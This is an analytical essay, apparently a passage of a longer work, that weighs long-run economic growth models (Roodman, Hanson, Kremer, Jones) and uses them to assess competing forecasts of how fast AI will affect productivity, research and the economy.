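With b at 0.5 and growth at 1% a year, that is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01), or 200 years. The first doubling takes 59 years, the next 41 and the next 29. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Growth would reach 2% after 100 years, 4% after 150 and 20% after 190.

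### Why nobody should take the date literally

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population since the birth of Jesus. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they seem to have chosen as a joke. By that day the world had a little over 8 billion people, and population growth had been slowing for more than half a century.

The equation produces infinity because it leaves out delays. It assumes that a new idea raises output everywhere at once, although countries have taken decades on average to adopt new technologies. It also assumes that population responds instantly to better techniques, although children take about twenty years to grow up. A human population can't grow much faster than 4% a year even when food is plentiful. In the example above, growth passes 4% about 50 years before the end, so a loop that depends on people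 must break down long before output becomes infinite.

The date is still useful as a deadline. If the equation has described growth well so far, something it leaves out must become important before that date. The economy could then level off, move to a new and faster growth process, or collapse. When Roodman added natural resources to a more detailed version of the model, his simulated economy grew explosively, used up its resources and then shrank.

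### Roodman's fit to twelve thousand years of output

In a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, Roodman made the most careful attempt to fit the equation. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

History did not follow a smooth curve, so Roodman added random shocks to his model. A shock such as the Black Death shrinks the economy and, because growth depends on size, also slows later growth. He fitted this version to the data and simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. The real series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This was not a very demanding test, because the simulated histories varied enormously. In one of the first twenty he ran, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not done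 so by 5000 CE.

In a second, stricter test, he fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the results. He repeated this for other dates, each time using only earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the percentiles for the 14 dates he tested should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. The chance that three particular consecutive dates all land above the 90th percentile is one in 1,000, and the chance of such a run anywhere among the 14 is about one in 100. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past.

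A threefold jump in the growth rate looks small on a chart with logarithmic scales. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) notes that the industrial revolution appears almost perfectly on trend when output and its doubling time are both plotted this way, but AI Impacts calls the analysis very crude and takes no view on the question. Roodman's test deserves more weight because it compares each jump with the size of earlier shocks.

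Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. He estimates b at about 0.55, so by the formula above, a smooth path to infinite output in 2047 requires growth of 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, in 2019. Growth was already well below that, averaging about 3.7% from 2000 to 2019. On the same path, output would have risen by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, but it rose by roughly a fifth.

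### Hanson's eras

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted a different kind of curve in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He combined several exponential curves and looked for the doubling times that best matched estimates spanning two million years. A fast-growing curve barely affects the total while it is small but later dominates it, much as a small, fast-growing industry can eventually speed up a national economy.

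In Hanson's best fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Output therefore grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. Hanson thought the next era could begin within a century and double output every two weeks or less. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, quotes this conclusion in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

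Hanson based the timing of the next acceleration on how much the economy grew in each era. Both earlier eras ended after output had grown a few hundredfold. By Roodman's figures, output grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, so another doubling or two would bring total growth close to that of the earlier eras.

The two-week figure depends heavily on one fitted number. It is based on a doubling time of 6.3 years, the rate at which Hanson's fitted curve eventually settles, but the world has never doubled its output that quickly. If we start from the 19 years that the latest doubling took, the next doubling time becomes four to seven weeks, which is still extremely fast. Hanson also considered a slower next era in which output doubled every two years. Even if that era lasted for twenty doublings, more than any era so far, it would be over in forty years.

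A larger weakness is that Hanson had only two transitions to work from, and two similar ratios could easily be a coincidence. The step from farming to industry involved coal, machines and science, none of which had much to do with the step from hunting to farming. Karnofsky accepts that there is no strong reason to think eras follow a regular pattern, and treats the extrapolation as a best guess if they do.

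### A single change of regime

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel argues that the evidence for a smooth acceleration is weak. He thinks Kremer's statistics show little more than that population grows faster now than it used to, and a single sudden jump in growth would produce much the same result. He also cites radiocarbon dates, which archaeologists use to estimate the size of ancient populations. These suggest that farming brought separate surges of growth in different regions. He thinks growth within each era was probably too irregular to fit a simple curve and kept low by a rough upper limit.

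Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tests whether b equals 1, but that growth still accelerates to infinity at any value above zero. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but he also accepts that the acceleration may have come in episodes.

A better way to tell the views apart is to check whether growth sped up during the farming era itself. The population table shows no obvious acceleration. Between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE the world's population grew 85-fold, so if b is 0.5, its growth rate should have risen about ninefold. Instead the rate moved between 0.04% and 0.12% with no clear trend. Growth then picked up after 1500, well before steam engines mattered, which fits badly with a sudden break in the late eighteenth century. Historians of Britain similarly disagree about when growth began there.

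Charles Jones showed in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) that growth can take off suddenly without a sudden cause. In his model, people find ideas, ideas support more people, and inventors receive part of output as a reward. Living standards barely change for thousands of years because population growth absorbs the gains from new ideas. Eventually ideas arrive too quickly for population to keep up, and income per person surges.

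*Was the Industrial Revolution inevitable?* (From Poverty to Progress) presents the population model as a claim that modern growth was only a matter of time, and objects that it ignores geography and politics. Only about 3% of people in traditional societies lived in cities, where most inventions outside farming came from, and rulers often took the surplus food that could have fed more townspeople. These are reasonable objections to explaining growth by population size. China had many times Britain's population in 1700, and a model of the whole world can't explain why Britain industrialised first.

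Jones's conclusion was also less fatalistic than his paper's title suggests. He found that the most important factor in the transition was a rise in the share of output going to inventors. That share depends on patents, courts and governments, and nothing in the feedback loop guarantees that it will rise. Under his model, some kind of take-off is therefore likely, but its date is not fixed, and there is no strong reason to expect a second one.

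### Does it matter that much of the data is guesswork?

A review in The New York Review of Books called Gregory Clark's graph of income per person since 1000 BCE "largely made up", because only a handful of crude estimates exist for ancient times. The same complaint applies to the series in this debate. The first two points in Roodman's data are 5,000 years apart. Researchers often fill such gaps by drawing a smooth line between guesses, so a smooth curve will naturally fit the resulting numbers.

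But the reviewer still found Clark's basic pattern plausible, and one part of it does not depend on ancient records. In a review of Davidson's work on explosive growth, the economist Benjamin Jones repeats an argument by Lant Pritchett. People need a minimum income to survive, so income can't have been growing at modern rates for long. If a country's income was five times the minimum in 1870 and had been growing 1% a year, it would have been at the minimum in about 1710 and below it before that, which is impossible.

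Population totals similarly limit how far off our estimates of early average growth can be. If the world had 2 million or 8 million people in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million, average growth over the next ten thousand years would still have been between 0.03 and 0.05% a year. We can be confident that growth is far faster now than it was then. We know much less about the path in between, which we would need to know to tell a steady acceleration from a series of jumps.

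Karnofsky replies that his conclusion would mostly hold even if better data ruled out a smooth acceleration. The main alternative, he says, would be that growth came in a series of eras, and Hanson's version of that view also points to a dramatic change this century. He adds that economists' growth models predict explosive growth under full automation, regardless of what happened in ancient times. He concedes that his case would be somewhat weaker if the historical data didn't fit a smooth acceleration.

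The point about economic models is fair, since a theory about machines doesn't depend on estimates of ancient populations. The point about eras is less convincing, because a list of eras shows only that growth has changed before, while a smooth acceleration would tie the growth rate to something we can measure. If Garfinkel is right, the list may contain only one well-documented change.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

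World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since more than halved. World output grew about 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% a year more recently. In Roodman's test, four values since 1990 were unusually low, because growth was slower than the model predicted from earlier history. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy, which defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, finds no sign that growth in the richest countries is speeding up either.

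Roodman points out that growth has slowed before and then recovered. The first millennium CE is one example, and sixty years of slower growth is a short time in a twelve-thousand-year record. He leaves open whether the current slowdown is permanent or a pause of about a century.

This reply is weaker than it sounds, because in a model where growth depends on the size of the economy, a slowdown should be measured in doublings of output rather than in years. The world's population did not double during the slow first millennium, while world output has doubled about three times since 1960. With b at 0.55, those three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, from 5% to about 15%, but it fell. Measured in doublings, the current slowdown has already lasted longer than the one after the fall of Rome. That is strong evidence that the old relationship between size and growth no longer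 holds, although it can't show whether another will replace it.

### Falling birth rates

The most likely reason for the change is that people stopped having more children as they grew richer. Kremer's loop depends on extra output supporting a larger population. In the nineteenth century, extra output increasingly raised incomes instead, and birth rates began to fall, first in France and later in most of the world. New ideas still made people richer, but they no longer led to a larger generation of inventors.

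Roodman's more detailed model suggests that the loop might work without population growth, because people can also invest in machines, education and research. In his simplest example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and of technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation invests enough to raise each input and the level of technology by an amount equal to its output. In the first generation, the inputs and technology each double from 1 to 2, which quadruples output to 4. In the next, they each rise by 4, from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold to 36.

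That example includes a growing workforce, but growth would still speed up without one. If workers account for 60% of the weight of inputs and their number stays constant, output grows about 2.6-fold in the first generation and 3.2-fold in the second. The result depends most on the assumption that doubling research spending doubles the improvement in technology. This looks badly wrong for the past century, when American productivity growth slowed despite far more research. Robert Solow's standard model avoids explosive growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever a country spends. That assumption is hard to believe for the past ten thousand years, but it fits the last 150 rather better.

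More people could still become researchers, especially in countries that have only recently grown rich. That could keep growth going for decades, but not forever, because the share of people working in research can't exceed 100%. There is no past example of the loop restarting once birth rates have fallen. Davidson argues that AI systems could take the place of the missing people, which would be a new mechanism.

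### How large a jump has a precedent?

Even people who doubt the fitted curves often argue that, because growth rose at least tenfold around the industrial revolution, nobody should rule out another tenfold rise. Clancy thinks this comparison is misleading. Britain's early growth averaged 0.07% a year, so ten times the average was only 0.7%. A good harvest could easily produce that in a farming country, and Clancy finds that such years were fairly common at the start of the industrial revolution. Ten times today's 2% would be 20%, and hardly any country grows that fast in a year except after a disaster or a windfall such as Guyana's discovery of oil.

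An economist in 1700 would often have seen 1% growth in a single year, so if she had heard a forecast of 1% growth, she would have been surprised only that it would last. To believe a forecast of 20% growth, an economist today has to accept both that growth will reach a rate almost no rich country has ever reached and that it will stay there.

Clancy measures the industrial revolution's acceleration in standard deviations, a measure of how much growth usually varies from year to year. Suppose growth in an old economy typically varied by 5 percentage points, and its average then rose by 1 point, a fifth of the usual variation. In a modern economy where growth varies by only 2 points, an equally unusual rise would be 0.4 points. Using real data, Clancy finds that a repeat of the industrial revolution, measured this way, would raise growth in the most advanced economies to about 2.8% a year.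 Output per person would then double every 25 years instead of every 35.

Benjamin Jones reaches a similar view with a simpler argument. He argues that ratios of growth rates are unreliable because the early rate was so close to zero. If growth rose from 0.3% to 3%, it rose tenfold, but if the true starting rate was 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold. Expecting another hundredfold rise would make 300% growth seem plausible. In both cases growth rose by about 3 percentage points, so he regards an increase of that size as the real precedent. The table applies each method to Clancy's British figures, with 2% as today's rate.

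| How to measure the acceleration | Britain, from 0.07% to 1.02% | The same again from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| As a ratio | About 15 times | About 30% a year |
| As a difference | 0.95 percentage points | About 3% a year |
| Against year-to-year variation (Clancy) | – | About 2.8% a year |

Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive to the starting rate, but doesn't think this settles the matter. He imagines two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. One says it has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise is possible. The other says it has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points. The first economist would have been right. Davidson also suggests using only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of world output, which would prevent anyone from choosing a starting rate close to zero.

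The story is a good warning against treating 3% as a ceiling, but Davidson chose the date knowing what came next. An economist who made the same tenfold argument in 1900 would have been wrong for well over a century. Neither the ratio nor the difference comes with a theory of why growth should change by that amount again.

Clancy's first claim is well supported. Estimates of Britain's average growth before 1700 range from 0.07 to 0.20% a year, so a year with ten times the average growth would have growth of 0.7 to 2%. Harvests varied enough to produce such years under any of these estimates.

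Clancy's figure of 2.8% depends more on the data. Errors in individual years of the reconstructed medieval series make growth look more variable than it was. If the true variation was half as large as the records suggest, the industrial revolution was twice as unusual by his measure. An equally unusual rise today would then take growth from 2% to 3.6%, rather than to 2.8%.

A more serious problem is that yearly variation may be the wrong comparison for a change that lasted generations. When a bad harvest cut output by 5% and a normal one restored it the next year, growth swung sharply but output returned to where it began. Such swings almost vanish in a 25-year average. Modern recessions are smaller, but rich countries often recover from them only partly, so less of the variation disappears in a long average. Comparing 25-year averages would therefore probably make the industrial revolution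 look more unusual and allow for a larger acceleration today. It would still be hard to justify growth of 20 or 30% a year this way, because the average would have to rise by 18 to 28 percentage points, compared with 0.8 in Clancy's estimate.

The method also treats whatever caused the industrial revolution as another draw from the same distribution as good and bad harvests. Someone who expects explosive growth is usually predicting a new cause, and we can't estimate the size of its effect from how much growth varied in the past. Moll and Imas reason from how AI might affect the economy, and their baseline of 4 to 5% is already well above Clancy's 2.8%, although they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

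## What the history implies for forecasts of AI's effects

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly and people who expect it to take only a few years often cite the same history, but disagree mainly about which part of it AI will resemble. Those who expect slow change usually start with electricity, which took about 40 years to raise American productivity. Those who expect fast change look further back, to the long period when a larger economy supported more people, who found more ideas.

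### The case for slow effects

*AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025), an essay by two computer scientists, makes the best-known case for slow effects. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a technology like electricity or the internet, so they expect its effects to be large but to take decades.

Technological change involves invention, which produces new methods such as large language models; innovation, which turns those methods into products; and diffusion, which may require new habits, kinds of organisation and laws. A better model speeds up only the early steps. If firms need ten years to reorganise around a product, they may still need most of that time even if the model inside it improves every few months.

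Kapoor and Narayanan take electrification as their model for AI, because factory owners had to learn by experiment how to hire, train and supervise people differently. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI developers may have to repeat this learning in each industry or even each firm. Companies' reluctance to share private data would slow them further. The history only partly supports this argument, because American factories with cheap hydroelectric power adapted within about ten years. Most people can already use a chatbot on a device they own, so cost should delay AI less than it delayed electrification.

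In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways their makers miss. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it flagged in testing were ones doctors already knew about.

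AI can learn quickly when its mistakes are harmless, as in games. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better than any person at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars learn in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more places and collect more data, but this has taken more than two decades because a crash can kill someone.

In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that releasing a product to millions of people is not the same as getting them to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, under 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose sharply after OpenAI made ChatGPT pick the model automatically. This partly undercuts their argument, because a small change to the product removed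 most of that delay at once.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu put a number on slow effects in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. His method multiplies two figures:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

He started from an estimate that AI could do or assist with about 20% of the economy's work, and assumed that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of that work, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cut the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour is only a little over half of total cost, so the saving on each task was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or under 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowered the total to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are unusually easy for AI to learn.

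The formula is reasonable for small changes, but its result depends heavily on the inputs. Later in 2024 the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula. Their results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, and the median, 0.68, was about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

Acemoglu's estimate already looks low. American workers surveyed in August 2025 said that AI saved them time equal to 1.6% of all working hours. If they used all of that time to produce more, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.9%, more than he expected in a decade. If they wasted half of it, the gain would still be about two-thirds of his ten-year total, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Workers may overstate the time they save, but AI has also improved since the survey.

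Acemoglu deliberately left out major scientific discoveries, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. His method is therefore of little use for assessing the fast case, which depends on AI making discoveries.

### How AI could restore the old loop

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy argues that AI could bring back the feedback loop between output and ideas, which broke when birth rates fell. If AI systems could do research as well as people can, the loop could work like this:

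1. Companies spend part of their income on chips and run AI researchers on them.
2. The AI researchers find better products, cheaper chips and better AI.
3. These raise income, and each dollar now also buys more research.
4. Companies spend part of the higher income on more AI researchers.

An example shows why it matters that companies could build workers as well as machines. Suppose labour has 60% of the weight in production and capital has 40%. Doubling the machines but not the workers multiplies output by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so each round of investment brings a smaller return. If companies can double both, output doubles. If AI researchers meanwhile raise productivity by 10%, output rises 2.2-fold. Companies then have more than twice as much to invest, and the next doubling takes less time.

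The loop could also run much faster than the old one, because a human population can't grow much more than 4% a year. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

The example assumes that AI can replace nearly all human work. If some of it still requires people, the number of people again limits output. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined this and eight other objections in a 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They found that most probably would not prevent growth about ten times as fast as today's. But they could not rule out that regulation or physical bottlenecks would prevent it, so they concluded that such growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

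### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast, with the first Moon landing in mid-1929.

Their argument compares growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast, or over twentyfold a year. Part of this growth comes from training the largest models with about 4.5 times as much computing power each year. Better training methods also cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year.

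AI's share of research could therefore go from tiny to dominant very quickly. Suppose people do 99 units of research and AI does 1. If human research grows 4% a year and AI research grows twentyfold a year, the total rises from 100 to about 123 after one year and to about 507 after two. At that rate, AI research effort would grow 130-fold in under two years, which would take human research effort a century at 5% a year.

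The weak point in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is the claim that more thinking would lead to faster progress. Keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so a large rise in effort may only keep progress steady. Computing power also can't grow this fast indefinitely, because chips, power stations and money would run short. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, and expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

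Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic about medicine. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argued that a few talented researchers make most of the important discoveries, often by inventing new tools, so millions of capable AI researchers could make many more. He accepted that experiments on living things take time, but thought clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work.

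This is partly true. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Penicillin's effect was so large that eight mice were enough to show it. But a larger effect helps less with diseases that develop over years.

### One slow step

Suppose a research project takes ten years. Nine of those years go on reading, calculating and writing, and one goes on an experiment that nobody can hurry. If AI makes the first 90% instant, the project takes one year, so it runs ten times as fast. Even a perfect AI could not make it run any faster. In general:

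speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time AI can't shorten + share it can ÷ how many times faster it does that share)

| Share of the time AI can shorten | Speed-up if AI does that part ten times as fast | Speed-up if that part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. If AI researchers achieved this only by doing the same projects faster, they would have to cut the time those projects took by at least 90%. Drug development in 2026 was far from this, because AI had barely shortened clinical trials.

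AI researchers could also run more projects at once. If each drug trial still takes seven years but ten times as many run at once, ten times as many drugs will arrive each year after the first seven years. This would require ten times as many patients, clinics and laboratories. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that societies would, or should, allow experiments on people to expand so quickly.

Some delays come from rules rather than physical limits. American regulators met to discuss Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its main trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this was partly because regulators must publish notice at least 15 days ahead. Governments could shorten delays like this without any new technology, but they couldn't shorten the time needed to observe a drug's side effects over two years.

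### Who does the adapting

An AI system might help redesign the office that uses it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. If AI could learn a job as a new employee does, by reading the files and asking colleagues, firms would not have to reorganise before using it. This is the best reason to doubt that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that many obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. More capable AI would not by itself get airlines, unions and Congress to agree on a replacement. This argument is convincing for public services and heavily regulated industries, but much less so for a new company that can organise itself around AI from the start.

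AI may also need experience of real work before it can do that work reliably. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises his view that developers have to wait for their products to fail in real use, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a possible way round this, in which an AI that became extremely good at coding would develop general skills, such as planning, and then need much less practice in other fields.

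Recent evidence is mixed. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built a computer operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. They still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can make progress on some tasks for a very long time. But building a known kind of program from detailed instructions is easier than working out what a hospital or a bank should change. In 2025, OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, so people were doing much of the adapting.

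### Whether gains in AI research compound

AI companies can use AI to improve AI without waiting for results from patients, and they have few outside firms to persuade. If each improvement made the next one larger, models could soon become far better than today's at many kinds of work. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though they use the term inconsistently, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Some apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself, while others reserve it for research that needs no people.

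Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask something narrower. Could progress in AI keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same? Their answer depends on how much better training methods improve AI, how much better AI increases research, and how much more research improves the methods again. In simplified form:

strength of loop = gain in AI from better methods × gain in research from better AI × gain in methods from more research

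Each gain is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in the step before it. If the loop's strength is 0.6, a 10% improvement in methods leads to another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. The loop speeds up progress, but its effect eventually fades. If the strength is 1.2, the same 10% leads to another 12%, then 14.4%, and progress keeps accelerating.

They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain per point has been about 9%, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6. They conclude that the loop is not yet producing self-sustaining acceleration, but that it is getting stronger and could do so in the near future.

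Both figures are rough. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which people tend to overestimate. The 15% depends partly on how fast training methods improve, and published estimates of that range from about threefold to tenfold a year. No AI company has published how much computing power it uses to run AI researchers. Given this uncertainty, the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to be reassuring.

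The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, AI can at most double its efficiency. Experiments are another limit, because extra AI researchers would have to share the chips that run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

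Even a self-sustaining loop might have little effect on the rest of the economy at first. A computer can check whether a new training method works, so AI may become very good at finding such methods without improving as much at jobs where success is harder to judge. Kapoor and Narayanan think outside bottlenecks would keep economic effects gradual even if AI learned to improve itself. But they say in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens.

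AI companies report that AI's role in their research is growing quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models, supervised by people, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

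If AI did 26% of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest as before, the laboratory would work only about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what AI does. Anthropic's figure is therefore better evidence of how fast AI's share of the work is rising than of how much faster its models are improving.

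### Companies can choose to slow down

The pace of AI depends partly on companies' decisions about what to train and when to release it, which a trend line can obscure. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of one kind of training until the 28th, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, after a safety incident during training, OpenAI announced another pause, this time covering most work on its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

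Other industries have made similar choices. Until 1932, an agreement between Britain's railway companies kept their London–Edinburgh trains slower than they could run. The AI pauses lasted only a few weeks, which matters little when economic effects take years. Longer pauses would be harder to maintain, since a company that stops alone may lose customers to rivals. Pauses still make the trend less certain than a curve through past results suggests, particularly if accidents become more serious or governments step in.

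### The limits of historical analogy

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the debate over whether AI will transform society is more about how to read the history of technology than about AI itself. As an early example of a misreading, they cite the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production had been doubling regularly and proposed a general "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

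The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He expects people to merge with AI in the mid-2040s. His pattern fits lighting well but not travel, where nothing has replaced the jet.

The usual analogies also rest on very few cases. Steam, electricity and computers all took decades to raise productivity. But even if only half of all such technologies were slow, three picked at random would all be slow one time in eight. The three cases are not independent either, since computers run on electricity and the same few countries led in all of them.

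With so few historical cases, a forecast depends heavily on which one the forecaster picks. In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) compare AI to the invention of writing because both help people think, and they expect its effects to arrive faster than those of steam. They cite ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in about two months as evidence. Yet writing is over 5,000 years old, and most of the world's adults could not read until around the middle of the twentieth century. If AI spread like writing, it would spread far more slowly than steam did. Their forecast depends instead on the internet, which lets a new product reach millions of people at once.

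The case for slow effects has a similar problem. The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects do not show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is fair, because anything that starts small and keeps doubling has gradual effects at first. In 2026, models are improving rapidly but productivity gains are small, which is what both sides would have expected at this stage.

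History is more useful for identifying causes of delay than for calculating an average delay. Factory owners kept serviceable steam engines, early motorists lacked smooth roads, and drug companies had to wait for trials. A forecaster can ask whether AI faces each of these obstacles. Many offices already have the computers they need, so old equipment should cause less delay than it did in factories. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, so power supply could cause more delay, and medical trials still take years.

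### What to forecast separately

Some forecasts seem to disagree because they define their terms differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's 2018 definition was a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040. AI could pass those exams years before it met OpenAI's definition, so forecasts for the two can have very different dates without contradicting each other.

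In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: methods, products, early adoption and the later adaptation of organisations. Forecasters could use similar stages and give a date and a measure for each.

| Stage | A possible measure | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Length of task a model completes half the time, and nine times in ten | Too few chips, too little data, a decision to pause |
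| Products | Share of real tasks a product finishes without help | Mistakes, safety tests |
| Use | Share of all working hours that involve AI | Cost, habits, laws |
| Adaptation | Share of firms that have reorganised work around AI | Old systems, disagreement among the people involved |
| Output | Output per hour, compared with a forecast without AI | Steps that AI can't shorten |

Forecasters should also state their assumptions, because identical forecasts can rest on different ones. Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance that world output will be growing more than 20% a year by 2045, and both think this can happen only if AI learns to do nearly all research. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will learn to do this and, if it does, a 20% chance that such growth will follow. The second puts these chances at 12.5% and 80%. If AI did learn to do nearly all research, the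 first would raise her forecast to 20% and the second would raise his to 80%.
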